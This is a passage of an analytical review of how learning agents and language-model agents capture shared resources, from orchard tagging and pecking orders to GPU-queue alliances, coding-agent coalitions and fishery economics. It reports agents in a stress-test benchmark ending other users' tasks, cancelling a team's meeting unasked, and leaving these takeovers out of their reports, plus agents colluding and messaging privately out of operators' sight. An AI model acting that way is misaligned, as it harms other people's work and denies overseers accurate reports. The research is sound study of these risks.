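Once all the agents can fire the beam, whether an agent gains by firing depends on how many others fire. Perolat and colleagues examined this with a Schelling diagram, which reduces a game to a choice between two options and plots the average payoff from each against the number of agents who choose one of them. Here, an agent either follows a policy that uses the beam, which makes it a tagger, or one that does not. The researchers estimated the payoffs by simulating the game with different mixtures of taggers and non-taggers.

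An invented example with three agents shows how to read such a diagram.

| Number of non-taggers | Each tagger earns | Each non-tagger earns | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | – | 30 |
| 1 | 14 | 8 | 36 |
| 2 | 18 | 7 | 32 |
| 3 | – | 6 | 18 |

If both of an agent's rivals tag, it earns 10 by tagging and 8 by abstaining. If only one rival tags, it earns 14 by tagging and 7 by abstaining, and if neither does, it earns 18 or 6. Tagging earns more in every case, so it is the dominant choice. All three agents therefore tag and earn 30 in total, although they would earn 36 if one of them abstained. None will abstain, because its own earnings would drop from 10 to 8.

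After 3,000 episodes of training, the actual diagram looked broadly like this. Tagging was the dominant strategy, so in equilibrium every agent tagged. Total reward, however, was highest when seven of the twelve agents did not tag. Once there were more than five non-taggers, each further agent that gave up tagging raised the earnings of the remaining taggers and lowered those of the other non-taggers. After only 500 episodes, by contrast, one more non-tagger reduced the returns of both groups.

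The late diagram supports only partial disarmament. The total was lower with twelve non-taggers than with seven, so some tagging helped the group. The taggers also earned more than the non-taggers at every mixture. To move the group from its equilibrium to its best total, seven agents would have to give up tagging while the other five kept it. People in that position might demand a share of the gains in return, but these agents have no way to make such a bargain or pay one another.

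### Is this a solution?

Dougherty, Greenberg and Kwiatkowski, who worked on the problem at AI Safety Camp, argued in a LessWrong retrospective that the paper offers no satisfactory answer to the safety problems it raises. Its agents relieve scarcity by disabling competitors or by keeping others out of part of the resource, which reduces equality. Both methods have alarming implications outside a simulation. They conceded that the paper did not aim to recommend safe solutions.

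Perolat and colleagues describe their work as an account of what learning agents do, and they put "solved" in quotation marks when they say that the agents solved the tragedy of the commons. They claim that trial and error may sometimes be enough to sustain a shared resource, without the negotiation, consensus-building or appeals to officials that people rely on. They note that territories have also emerged in real fisheries and among people in a laboratory version of the orchard. The objection is a valid warning to anyone who designs such systems, but it does not refute this descriptive claim.

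The replication by Dougherty and colleagues is a more direct challenge. They built their own orchard for ten agents and compared training with and without the beam. Tagging raised total rewards, as in the original study, but it lowered sustainability, where Perolat and colleagues had found an increase. The two orchards differed in several ways, including the map and the rule that an episode ended as soon as the apples ran out, and Dougherty and colleagues report only one trial of each condition. This isn't enough evidence to overturn the earlier result, but it does suggest that agents knocking one another out will not protect a stock under all conditions, even if each ends up with more apples.

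Dougherty and colleagues had hoped to get better results with a reputation score that all the agents could see. An agent's score fell when it fired at another agent or picked an apple whose loss would harm the orchard. The agents fired slightly less often, but rewards, sustainability and equality hardly changed. The researchers suspected that the agents were too similar to learn which ones to treat differently.

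### Holding a place by being there first

An agent can also keep others out by occupying the resource. *Competing for Resources*, a 2021 American Physical Society talk by De Mulatier, Pinneri and colleagues, models agents that never fight. Several resources offer different payoffs, and each can serve only one agent at a time. An agent that finds a resource occupied has to look for another and incurs a penalty for doing so.

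In simulations by De Mulatier and colleagues, agents all earned the same on average when there was enough room, though they might each use a different set of resources. When there were too many agents, some learned to establish themselves on a resource of medium value and earned more than the rest. The researchers call these agents property owners and found that they owed their position to luck during learning.

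The successful owners did not hold the best resource, possibly because it attracts too many rivals. Suppose it yields 10, but five agents head for it first and each gets there in time on one occasion in five. Each then gets only 2 on average, and the four who miss it must also spend effort on another search. A resource that yields 5 is better for an agent who can count on finding it free, provided the others have learned not to try it. They stay away without being threatened, because looking there has usually been a waste of effort.

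An agent can settle in a resource patch without excluding others if the patch is large enough for everyone. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) simulated language-model agents gathering energy. Agents running on GPT-4.1-mini stayed inside resource patches once they had plenty of energy and could not reproduce any further, while agents running on GPT-4o kept exploring. *TerraLingua* (2026), which classifies behaviour in societies of language-model agents, sets a stricter standard for what it calls collective territoriality, requiring several agents to defend or patrol the same zone together.

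### Pecking orders

In the orchard, an agent has to keep firing to keep others away. It would save a lot of time if its rivals learned to give way. In *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024) used the game of Chicken to study how that can happen. Two agents meet, and each plays either hawk or dove. If a hawk meets a dove, the hawk earns 5 and the dove loses 2. Two doves earn nothing, and two hawks lose 10 each.

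Rachum and colleagues trained 300 populations of six agents. In every episode the agents met in random pairs, and each observed only its opponent's identity. The populations settled into stable pecking orders, in which one member of a pair nearly always played hawk and the other dove. Nothing about the agents determined which ones dominated. The 300 populations arrived at 248 different orders, and only 17 of those contained a cycle, such as A dominating B, B dominating C and C dominating A.

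Once such an order exists, no subordinate can improve its position by rebelling alone, because an agent that plays hawk against its superior meets another hawk and loses 10 instead of 2. In a perfectly linear order, the agents earn an average of 5, 3.6, 2.2, 0.8, −0.6 and −2 per encounter, from the top rank to the bottom.

If the agents could not recognise one another and all settled on the same mixture of hawk and dove, each would play hawk 5 times in 13 and lose about 0.8 per encounter. In the pecking order, five of the six agents do better than that and the lowest-ranked does worse. The bottom two would be better off under a truce in which everyone always plays dove and earns nothing.

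The comparison with a truce depends heavily on the payoffs Rachum and colleagues chose. A hawk and a dove earn 3 between them, while two doves earn 0, so submission is more productive than sharing in this game. Their experiment is good evidence that independent learners can create and maintain a pecking order, but it can't show that a pecking order is generally better for a group than an even split. The top agent also doesn't have a monopoly, since it wins only 5 of the 15 possible pairings. The game has no stock to deplete, so the experiment doesn't test how a dominant agent would treat an orchard.

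The hierarchy depended on agents recognising one another. When Rachum and colleagues gave agents increasingly unreliable information about whom they were facing, the difference between dominant and subordinate behaviour shrank. The hierarchy could also survive the replacement of most of its members. The researchers moved some trained agents into a new population of untrained ones and checked whether the newcomers' relations with one another matched those in the original group. With only two veterans and four newcomers, the median match was 80%, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The veterans consistently yielded to some newcomers and bullied others, and the newcomers learned their ranks from that. An operator who replaced four of six agents to break up an entrenched hierarchy might therefore find that it formed again.

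### When the others stand aside

Some behavior in recent experiments with language models looks like capture of a shared orchard. Mao and Perrault (2026), in *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, put seven small language models into an orchard with six patches of apples for 400 steps. Each model chose from a list of feasible actions, and ordinary code then carried out the movements. Before training, the models emptied all six patches by about step 200. After training, an average of about two and a half patches survived to the end, and the group collected 98 apples per episode instead of 77. Roughly two agents harvested while the rest waited.

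In Mao and Perrault's orchard game, five agents stood idle while two ate, but every agent was trained on the total collected by the team. An agent that waited received as much credit for another agent's apple as for its own, so it lost nothing by waiting and had no reason to compete. The same behaviour would be a striking case of exclusion if each agent were rewarded only for its own apples. Mao and Perrault call it restraint, which is a fair description of the team. They report how many apples each agent ate in a river-cleaning game but not in the orchard, so we don't know whether the same two agents always did the harvesting. Even if they did, the other five would have received the same reward as those two.

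The same pattern would mean something very different if the agents worked for seven separate principals and kept what they picked. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) is closer to that setting. It gives each of five language-model agents a beam and instructs each one that only its own points count.

Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, studied an intermediate case with seven reinforcement learners. Each agent kept its own apples, but its training objective could also give weight to how the others were doing. An agent hit by another's beam loses 50 points instead of getting a time-out, and the agent that fires loses 1 point. In one version, each agent could see the others' true rewards and benefited when their average rose. These benevolent agents collected far more apples than purely selfish ones, but almost all the extra apples went to a single agent.

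Mohamed and colleagues detected this with Nash welfare, a measure based on the geometric mean of the agents' returns, which falls sharply when any agent gets very little. If one agent has 600 apples and six others have 10 each, the total is 660 but Nash welfare is only about 18. If all seven have 30, the total is 210 and Nash welfare is 30. The benevolent agents harvested more than the selfish ones but had lower Nash welfare.

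Mohamed and colleagues do not establish how the leading agent got ahead. It may have fired at the others, or they may have left the apples to it. The objective makes the second possibility easy to imagine, because an agent that cares about the others' average is indifferent to which of them gets the apples. Six such agents have little reason to resist a seventh that takes nearly everything, so a near-monopoly can arise without any agent wanting to exclude the others.

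Penalizing agents for inequality did not reliably help. In another version, the agents lost reward whenever they earned more or less than the others, and they could again see everyone's true rewards. Some almost stopped harvesting, others fired at one another, and the group ended with an average total of −1,935. An agent that is behind can narrow the gap by hurting the leader, even if it gains no apples.

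Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fairness over Equality* that when agents have unequal abilities, one may earn less than another even though both are cooperating fully. If training penalises the raw difference, the weaker agent may turn uncooperative to close it. They instead compare each agent's recent reward with the lowest and highest levels it has experienced so far, and they report that cooperation then emerges faster in unequal groups. This correction could hide exclusion, however. If others have kept an agent out of the orchard since the start, its highest level is near zero, so a single stolen apple would put it at the top of its own scale. For that moment, it would appear to be doing as well as the agents keeping it out.

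## Capturing queues and priority among language-model agents

In the simulated orchard, an agent had to hit a rival 40 times to keep it out for a whole episode. When agents take turns on a resource, one change to the order can have the same effect. Suppose a machine runs one task at a time and will be available for H hours. If the tasks ahead of agent k take d₁, d₂ and so on up to dₖ₋₁ hours, agent k can finish its own task, of length dₖ, only if

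d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ ≤ H

If H is large enough for everyone, an agent's place in the queue affects only how long it waits. If H is too small, an agent near the back gets nothing, and whoever sets the order decides which agent that is. Suppose a machine has ten hours left and three agents each have a four-hour task. The third agent will find two hours remaining, which are useless to it if its task has to run without a break. Moving it up one place would let it finish, but the agent it overtook would then run out of time.

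An agent that loses its turn in this way keeps its permission to use the machine, and nobody attacks it. The machine's records would show only tasks running in a permitted order. This is still a form of exclusion, because another agent has acted to move it back in the queue. Unlike the orchard's learners, language models can work out in advance when the hours will run out, and they can trade favours.

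### Twenty cheap hours

Huang and colleagues studied monopolisation using a GPU queue small enough to work through by hand. Three agents, A, B and C, each have a job with a six-hour stage followed by a four-hour stage. The machine costs $30 an hour for the first 20 hours and $150 an hour for the next 24. Each stage must run without pausing and fit within one price band. Each agent starts with $180, exactly enough for six hours at the lower price, and receives $500 when it completes its first stage. Agents cannot borrow, and each aims to finish both stages while spending as little as possible.

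The agents queue in the order A, B, C. When an agent finishes a stage, it goes to the back and may send one other agent to the front. Sending another agent forward requires taking last place, but the agent was going there anyway, so it loses nothing unless there is a fee.

When the move was free, A and C tended to form an alliance, and the cheap hours went like this:

| Cheap hours | Agent running | Stage | What the agent does on finishing |
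|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | A | First | Sends C to the front |
| 7–12 | C | First | Sends A to the front |
| 13–16 | A | Second | Sends C to the front |
| 17–20 | C | Second | Nothing left to do |

B reached the head of the queue three times, and each time the agent that had just finished a stage put another agent ahead of B. After 20 hours, A and C had finished their jobs. B still had its $180, but it could not start because its first stage now cost $900.

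### Why A and C helped each other

In the six trials Huang and colleagues describe, A promoted C four times and never promoted B. In some logs, A planned an alliance, noting that C's first stage would leave eight cheap hours, enough for both A's and C's second stages if B used none. That was correct, because B's first stage would have left only two. In other logs, A saw no difference to its own profit and promoted C to unsettle the others, remarking that this "introduces instability for my competitors at no cost to me."

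A never promoted B because B was already next in line, so promoting it would have changed nothing. B was also a poor choice of ally because it would have owed A nothing for a place it already had, whereas C received a favour it could return. B had done nothing to provoke the others and lost out only because it was second in the queue.

C often returned the favour. In one log it called promoting B a "shortsighted betrayal" of A. Huang and colleagues present this as gratitude, but in the same log C also noted that B would now run out of money and leave the remaining cheap hours to C. Gratitude and self-interest would both have led to the same choice, so we can't tell from the log which one mattered. The experiment also didn't test whether the reasons a model writes down determine its choice.

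With only six trials, A's four promotions are compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from about 30% to 90%, if the trials were independent. The counts are also inconsistent. Huang and colleagues write that after receiving A's help, C promoted A in four of six trials and B in two of six, but A had helped C in only four trials, so there are two more replies than favours. C may have had a move in the other two trials as well, since it also completes a first stage when nobody jumps the queue. In that case, A and C promoted each other in at least two trials and at most four. The appendix contains excerpts from the logs but no trial-by-trial results that could settle this.

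### Did the alliance waste the machine?

Huang and colleagues warn that this kind of capture reduces throughput and can leave jobs unfinished even when ordinary scheduling could have completed them all. Their example doesn't support this, because there were never enough cheap hours for all three jobs. If nobody uses the promotion move, A, B and C each complete their first stage, which uses 18 cheap hours and leaves two, too few for a second stage. At the higher price a second stage costs $600 and each agent has $500, so none of them finishes.

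The table compares that outcome with the alliance and with the results Huang and colleagues report for promotions costing $80 each. The cash figures follow from the prices and rewards.

| | No promotions | Free promotions | $80 promotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of stages | A, B, C | A, C, A, C | A, C, A |
| Cheap hours used | 18 | 20 | 16 |
| Stages completed | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Whole jobs completed | 0 | 2 | 1 |
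| A's final cash | $500 | $380 | $300 |
| B's final cash | $500 | $180 | $180 |
| C's final cash | $500 | $380 | $420 |

The alliance completed four stages instead of three, and no other order could have fitted more into 20 hours. The result was highly unequal, because B lost its first stage and the $500 that came with it. But the alliance's order used the machine no less productively than the plain queue. Serving whole jobs in order of arrival would also have finished two jobs, with C losing out instead of B.

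However, the alliance leaves the three agents with less money between them, $940 compared with $1,500 in the plain queue, because the rules specify no payment for the second stage. The alliance is therefore better overall only if each finished job is worth more than $280 to the agent's principal, on top of the first-stage payment. That seems likely, since finishing was the agents' goal, but the experiment assigns no dollar value to a finished job.

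A slightly larger starting budget would have reversed the result. With $280 each instead of $180, all three agents could have run their first stages cheaply and then just afforded their second stages at the higher price, so the plain queue would have completed six stages. A and C would still have had a reason to ally, because the alliance would have saved each of them $480 on the second stage. B would still have been unable to pay $900, so the alliance would have completed only four stages. The danger that Huang and colleagues describe would therefore arise with slightly larger budgets, though it does not arise in the setup they chose.

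The $80 fee did not help B. Huang and colleagues report that A and C still helped each other at first, which let A finish its job. A then had no reason to pay for another promotion, and C's second stage never ran. C had spent $80 to move A ahead but completed no more work than it would have in the plain queue. The four cheap hours left were too few for B's first stage. They were exactly enough for C's second stage, but C was behind B in the queue.

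Huang and colleagues conclude that the fee reduced monopolisation failures, though they give no count for either condition. They record a failure only if some agents use up the entire cheap window while another cannot finish. If the last four hours stood idle, a run with the fee would not count as a failure, even though B was just as thoroughly excluded and the machine did less work. Some or all of the reported improvement may therefore come from how they defined failure.

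### Bargaining among coding agents

The GPU agents had one job each and a single way of influencing the queue. Kumar and colleagues' five coding agents could bid, message and vote, and they worked through up to four tasks in succession. After each task, an agent wrote a report on its progress and negotiations, which it could consult during the next. Kumar and colleagues told the agents to treat the bids as the main basis for the order, so the agents added any other arrangement themselves.

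One reason to study this is that agents have already invented access rules outside experiments. Kumar and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, turned a shared software cache into a message board. The agents used conventions such as HOLD and VETO to manage shared files.

An early round among agents running on GLM-5.3 shows how a favour can start. Three agents each wanted the machine for 120 seconds, and they bid 250, 220 and 150 credits. The lowest bidder told the highest that it would not contest first place, and asked for consideration later, when their needs might differ. The highest bidder agreed to take need as well as price into account in future rounds. The lowest bidder had therefore received a promise about later priority in exchange for a place it was going to lose anyway.

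Kumar and colleagues collected more than 1,500 records of agents from eight models and had language models classify the behaviour in the negotiations into 21 kinds. One kind is the exclusionary coalition, in which an agent grants a slot to a favoured partner even though others who want it have similar requests and circumstances. The table gives the percentage of negotiating rounds in the first task that showed each behaviour. A zero means the classifiers recorded none.

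| Model | Returning or trading favours | Forming a coalition | Exclusionary coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 19 | 14 | 2 |
| Kimi K3 | 13 | 10 | 3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 18 | 27 | 0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 21 | 16 | 6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Exclusion was rare even among the models that did it. GLM-5.3 formed coalitions more often than any other model but had no recorded cases of exclusion, which makes sense if two agents merely agree to alternate when they would otherwise tie. Alternation can still harm outsiders if it gives the two agents turns they wouldn't have won without the agreement. Kumar and colleagues compare it to bid rotation, in which supposed competitors take turns winning contracts.

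Coalitions appeared only in the newer, more capable models. With more reasoning time, GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, used more varied tactics but formed no coalitions and exchanged no favours. Memory was also necessary. When GLM-5.3 agents could not remember earlier rounds, the share of rounds with coalitions fell from 27% to zero, and so did the share with favours. This is unsurprising, since a promise about the next round is useless to an agent that will have forgotten it. Agents that did remember sometimes kept their promises to their own disadvantage, and one wrote that "a commitment that only holds when it's free isn't a commitment."

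Much of this bargaining was private. Agents sent each other at least one direct message in 62% of GLM-5.3's rounds during the first task, compared with 13% of GPT-5.6 Luna's. An operator who looked only at bids and final orders would have missed the reasons for many of GLM-5.3's decisions.

The agents also made rules for everyone, and these could favour particular agents without any coalition. In one case they settled ties by task number, lowest first. The agent that proposed this rule called it neutral, and everyone can apply it without further discussion. But an agent keeps the same task for many rounds, so the one with the highest number loses every tie until the next task begins.

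These relationships tended to weaken as a run went on, and the agents began to outbid one another. Between the first and last quarters of a run, the median winning bid rose from 350 to 625 credits among GLM-5.3 agents and from 300 to 875 among Kimi K3 agents. Kumar and colleagues suspect that their design contributed to this, because the report after each task encouraged agents to abandon any strategy that had not completed it. The tasks were so hard that no agent of any model completed the first one, so every strategy, including cooperation, would have looked like a failure.

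### Buying the front of the queue

Kumar and colleagues tested whether an agent with more money could keep first place without allies. They gave one agent 500 more credits than the other four and recorded how often it won first place as it spent its budget.

| Credits the richer agent has left | GLM-5.3: rounds entered | GLM-5.3: rounds won | GPT-5.6 Luna: rounds entered | GPT-5.6 Luna: rounds won |
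|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two-thirds | 78 | 45% | 44 | 84% |
| One-third to two-thirds | 28 | 25% | 3 | 33% |
| Less than one-third | 28 | 11% | 17 | 53% |

The richer GLM-5.3 agent spent heavily at the start of each task, then ran short of credits and lost most of the later rounds. Its average bid was 472 credits while it had most of its budget and 81 once it had spent more than two-thirds. It won 34% of the rounds it entered. The richer GPT-5.6 Luna agent won 73%, and it still took first place in over half its rounds when its credits were low.

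GPT-5.6 Luna formed no coalitions in the earlier comparison, yet here one of its agents came closer to lasting control than any agent in a GLM-5.3 coalition is known to have come. Unequal budgets were enough to produce this, without any relationship between the agents. However, the GLM-5.3 result shows that an early advantage may not last. The two models used the same extra credits so differently that neither result is a safe basis for predicting how a third model would use them.

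No agent came close to controlling the queue without an extra budget. In runs with fixed bids, the most successful agent took 25% to 28% of first places, depending on the model. An equal share among five agents would be 20%, and luck alone would usually put one of them somewhat above that. The winner of one round won the next 34% to 39% of the time. Kumar and colleagues consider this roughly what chance would produce, which is correct if about three agents compete in each round. If all five compete, the chance rate is only 20%, and winning one round would considerably improve an agent's odds in the next.

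When Kumar and colleagues gave GLM-5.3 agents different deadlines, some agents with little time left excluded themselves by no longer bidding, because they judged that they could not finish. Agents with little time left bid more than the others in the first two tasks but less in the third, averaging 70 credits against 225. In the fourth task the gap nearly disappeared, with averages of 219 for those agents and 236 for the others, so the evidence for a change in behaviour comes mostly from the third. An agent that withdraws saves credits and leaves the machine to agents that can use it, but its principal may not have wanted it to give up.

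All these win rates measure how often an agent came first, not how much machine time it got. An agent in second place usually still runs its task, unlike B in the GPU queue, for which falling one place behind was fatal. A 45% win rate therefore doesn't mean that the richer agent had 45% of the machine's time, let alone that its rivals had too little to do their work.

Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established whether the agents' arrangements help or harm the group. To find out, they would need to relate the arrangements to missed deadlines, task progress and each agent's share of machine time, and compare the results with those of a central scheduler. The answer is hard to guess because, in the GPU arithmetic, the same alliance completes more work than the plain queue with one starting budget and less with another. Kumar and colleagues also worry that advanced agents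 could form coalitions that cheaper ones can't join, which would disadvantage people who can't afford better agents. This is a conjecture, since they leave mixed groups of models to future work.

### Ending the task that holds the resource

An agent with enough access to a machine can stop whatever is running and take the resource instead of bargaining for a turn. Kumar and colleagues mention this as a known problem and cite Xie and colleagues, who recorded successful takeovers in 44.5% of runs on their benchmark.

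Ignorance of the conflict explains only part of the 44.5% figure. Xie and colleagues had a language model examine the full record of each run, and it found deliberate interference with the existing task in 57.1% of runs. This rate is higher because some attempts failed to dislodge the existing task, or dislodged it without getting the new one to work. Agents explicitly recognised the conflict in 64.7% of runs, and interfered anyway in 68.5% of those. Of the runs in which an agent reported the conflict to the user, it stopped and let the user decide in only 19.4%.

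Xie and colleagues tested 17 models in 30 combinations with three coding tools. Successful takeover rates ranged from 25.2% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 61.2% for Qwen3.8-Max, both running in Claude Code. The kind of resource mattered even more. Agents deliberately interfered in 84.0% of runs when both tasks needed the same exclusive name or address, but in only 27.3% when the tasks could share capacity at reduced speed.

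Agents also took over reservations, which are places in a queue. In one run, an agent using Qwen3.8-Max had to book a room for eight people and found that a team's regular meeting occupied the only suitable one. It cancelled the meeting without negotiating with anybody, booked the room and told the user only that the room was booked and the invitations sent. Across the 20 everyday cases of this sort, agents completed such takeovers in 26.9% of runs.

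Adding one sentence that asked agents to avoid affecting other tasks helped only a little, lowering the rate of successful takeovers to 38.2%. A sentence authorising them to stop other tasks if necessary raised the rate by about six percentage points. Neither sentence made much difference to how often agents noticed the conflict, but both changed how they responded to it.

Xie and colleagues describe their benchmark as a stress test because they built every case around a conflict and gave every agent the technical means to resolve it by force. These percentages therefore don't estimate how often agents end one another's work in ordinary use. They ran most combinations of case and instruction only once. Each run ended after a single conflict, so the results don't show whether an agent would keep control of a resource if the losing agent's principal restarted the task or complained.

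In 31.9% of the deliberate and successful takeovers that Xie and colleagues audited, the agent's final answer mentioned neither the conflict nor its own part in ending the other task. They call this deceptive concealment, although an omission does not by itself show an intention to deceive. The user would believe that the work had gone smoothly, and the owner of the other task would find only that it had stopped, so neither would know enough to complain about the takeover.

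## Whether a sole controller preserves the resource

An agent that wins sole control of an orchard can still deplete it, although economists have mostly expected a single owner to preserve a resource that many harvesters would exhaust. In their standard account, the owner avoids taking too much because the owner alone bears the resulting loss. Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, argued that most problems described as depletion or overexploitation of fisheries reflect the fact that the sea yields no economic rent, meaning no surplus over the cost of harvesting. Karpoff (2021) prefers this diagnosis to the better-known one in Garrett Hardin's 1968 essay "The Tragedy of the Commons". Hardin blamed free will in a world of limited capacity and called for coercion, whereas Gordon and his successors blamed rights of use that exclude nobody.

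The argument for a single owner depends on what the owner wants, what it knows and how long it expects to remain the owner. Artificial agents may differ from the owner of a fishery in all three respects.

### One owner against many

The Gordon–Schaefer model combines Gordon's economics with a model of fish growth by the biologist Milner Schaefer. Suppose the stock x regrows by 0.5x(1 − x/100) per period, as in the R* example. Harvesters put in effort E, measured in boat-days for a fishery, and catch 0.01Ex. Each unit of catch sells for 1, and each unit of effort costs 0.2.

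Under open access, newcomers arrive as long as effort is profitable. One unit of effort earns 0.01x and costs 0.2, so entry stops when the stock x falls to 20. The stock then regrows by 8 per period, which 40 units of effort harvest at a cost of 8, leaving no profit. This is the R* rule applied to boats instead of organisms, and it leaves the same low stock as type A did in the earlier example.

A sole owner can choose the stock. Holding it steady at x takes 50(1 − x/100) units of effort, so the surplus per period is

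0.5x(1 − x/100) − 10(1 − x/100) = 0.5(x − 20)(1 − x/100)

The surplus is zero at stocks of 20 and 100 and greatest halfway between them, at 60.

| | Stock | Effort | Harvest | Cost | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open access | 20 | 40 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Maximum sustainable yield | 50 | 25 | 12.5 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Sole owner | 60 | 20 | 12 | 4 | 8 |

The sole owner catches 50% more fish than the competing harvesters did together, with half the effort. It also leaves more fish in the water than the largest sustainable catch requires, because fish take less effort to catch when they are plentiful.

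Cheaper harvesting widens the gap between the stock left under open access and the stock left by a sole owner. If effort costs 0.1 instead of 0.2, the open-access stock falls to 10, while the owner's falls only to 55. If effort is free, open access leaves nothing and the owner keeps the stock at 50. Effort can realistically be free to a software agent when its principal pays for it. Johnston (2005) similarly attributes the most serious collapses of natural resources more to state subsidies for overuse than to the freedom to take.

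The sole owner can be a group rather than one person or firm. When the Northeast Fisheries Science Center, a US government laboratory, examined sole ownership of fisheries, it counted common property as one form. The model requires only that whoever sets the total harvest counts the whole loss from a smaller stock, which a group with a binding agreement could do.

The case for enclosing a resource also assumes that the owner controls all of it. As an exception, Banzhaf (2026) gives the example of a burglar alarm that sends burglars to the house next door. Similarly, the agents that the armed agent drove away in Perolat and colleagues' orchard went on harvesting elsewhere.

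### Impatience

The owner in the table values a fish caught in ten years as highly as one caught today, and this affects the result. According to *Tribute to Anthony Scott on the Fiftieth Anniversary of the Publication*, Scott (1955) found in *The Fishery* that a sole owner who looks only at the current season produces exactly the same outcome as open access. Such an owner keeps fishing as long as the next fish is worth more than it costs to catch, and so do competing boats. The outcomes differ only when the owner considers how this season's catch affects later ones.

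Clark (1973), in *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species*, took this further. Suppose harvesting is free and the owner discounts the future at a rate d per period. A fish left in the water adds to future growth, while a fish sold now earns d per period as money in the bank. The owner therefore holds the stock where its marginal growth equals the discount rate:

0.5 − 0.01x = d, so x = 50(1 − d/0.5)

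At a discount rate of d = 0.1, the most profitable stock for the owner to keep is 40. At d = 0.5 it is zero, because even the last few fish cannot multiply faster than money earns interest. The owner then makes the most profit by selling every fish immediately, even without competitors.

When effort costs 0.2, the owner has another reason to leave fish in the water, because fish are cheaper to catch when the stock is larger. The best stock then solves x² − (60 − 100d)x − 2,000d = 0.

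| Discount rate per period | Stock if effort is free | Stock if effort costs 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 60 |
| 0.1 | 40 | 54 |
| 0.25 | 25 | 46 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 37 |
| 1 | 0 | 29 |
| No regard for the future | 0 | 20 |

The last row of the right-hand column shows Scott's short-sighted owner, whose stock is back at the open-access level. Clark's liquidation result thus depends heavily on harvesting costs staying low when little of the stock is left. Sinn (1982) similarly restored a postulate of Gordon's that an influential harvesting model had dropped, and found that extinction was no longer the best plan, even for a very slow-growing species.

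Some populations die out below a minimum size, which makes a sole controller less likely to preserve them. In the model here, by contrast, a few fish can rebuild the stock. Cropper (1988), in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, showed that a profit-maximising owner of a population with such a threshold will harvest it to extinction if it starts small enough, whatever the discount rate. An agent that takes over a resource after a long contest has depleted it may therefore find it more profitable to harvest what is left than to let it recover.

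Patience can also make a sole owner unnecessary. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) calculated what would happen to an energy reserve under one planner and under four self-interested users when demand was 20% above the fastest possible regrowth. It expressed patience as a discount factor, the weight given to each round relative to the one before. With a factor of 0.90, the planner sustained the reserve, while the four users left it on average 58% below its most productive level. With a factor of 0.95, the four users sustained it too. This could not happen under Gordon's open access, where newcomers would take whatever patient users left.

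### Insecure tenure

A patient owner behaves like an impatient one if it expects to lose the resource. Suppose a fishery's owner has a discount rate of 0.1 and faces a constant 0.2 risk per period of being displaced without compensation. Both reduce the value to the owner of leaving fish in the water, so it acts as if its discount rate were 0.3 and holds the stock at 44 instead of 54, or at 20 instead of 40 if effort is free. Repeated challenges can therefore damage a resource even when they all fail, because they make the controller expect to lose it sooner.

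An owner that knows when it will leave can manage the stock well for most of its tenure and sell it off at the end. In the example, a quick final harvest that reduces the stock from 60 to 20 brings in 40 and costs about 22. The surplus of 18 is a little over what two normal periods would yield. The next owner then has to wait about 3.6 periods without harvesting for the stock to recover. If effort is free, the departing owner takes the whole stock, which then cannot recover.

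Whether the owner cares about its successor also matters. Ekeland, Karp and Sumaila (2014), in *Equilibrium resource management with altruistic overlapping generations*, modelled a fishery that passes from one generation to the next, where people may discount the welfare of the unborn more heavily than their own future welfare. The equilibrium policy did not depend on how much the living cared about the unborn, as long as they cared at all. This is encouraging if it holds for other controllers, but an artificial agent may give no weight to its successor.

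### Other aims, and ignorance

An owner might also want something other than a steady harvest. If the land under an orchard would earn 10 per period as a car park and the orchard earns 8, even a patient and secure owner cuts down the trees. An agent that needs 40 units of timber for one job has no use for the forest once it has them. A controller that values a large stock for its own sake would harvest too little, which preserves the resource but wastes most of what it could yield.

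A controller that intends to preserve the resource can still deplete it by misjudging how fast it regrows. If the controller fixes its harvest at 13 per period, just above the maximum sustainable yield, a stock that starts at 60 runs out after about 43 periods. When the stock is at 50, it shrinks by only 0.5 per period, which would be hard to notice in noisy data.

Even the correct harvest can exhaust the stock if it is set as a fixed quota. Taking 12 per period holds the stock at 60, but if disease or a bad season pushes it below 40, regrowth no longer covers the quota and the stock falls to zero. Taking a fifth of the stock each period gives the same harvest of 12 at 60 and lets the stock recover from a shock.

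Many of the experiments in this field tell agents the regrowth rule. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2025) tests language-model agents in economic environments whose rules they have to discover by deliberate exploration. A real controller would usually have to discover the regrowth rule too, and it can damage a fragile stock if it explores by overharvesting.

### Conserving by withholding supply

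So far the owner has sold its harvest at a price it could not influence. If it is also the only seller, it can raise the price by harvesting less. Suppose the price is 2.5 minus one-eighth of the harvest, so a harvest of 12 still sells at 1.

| | Stock | Harvest | Price | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open access | 10 | 4.7 | 1.92 | 0 |
| Owner that takes the price as given | 60 | 12 | 1.00 | 8 |
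| Owner that sets the price | 78 | 8.6 | 1.43 | 10 |

The monopolist keeps the largest stock of the three, at its customers' expense. Banzhaf lists monopoly power in the market for the harvest among the exceptions to the case for enclosure. Whether buyers would do better under open access depends on how badly it depletes the stock. Here they get more from the monopolist, at a lower price, because the crowd has overfished so severely. With a hardier stock or costlier effort, the crowd might supply more than the monopolist.

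A monopolist may conserve a resource by selling less of it to keep the price high, but this requires paying customers. An agent that harvests processor time or apples for its own use has no price to keep high, so we should not expect the same restraint from it.

### Which conditions artificial agents meet

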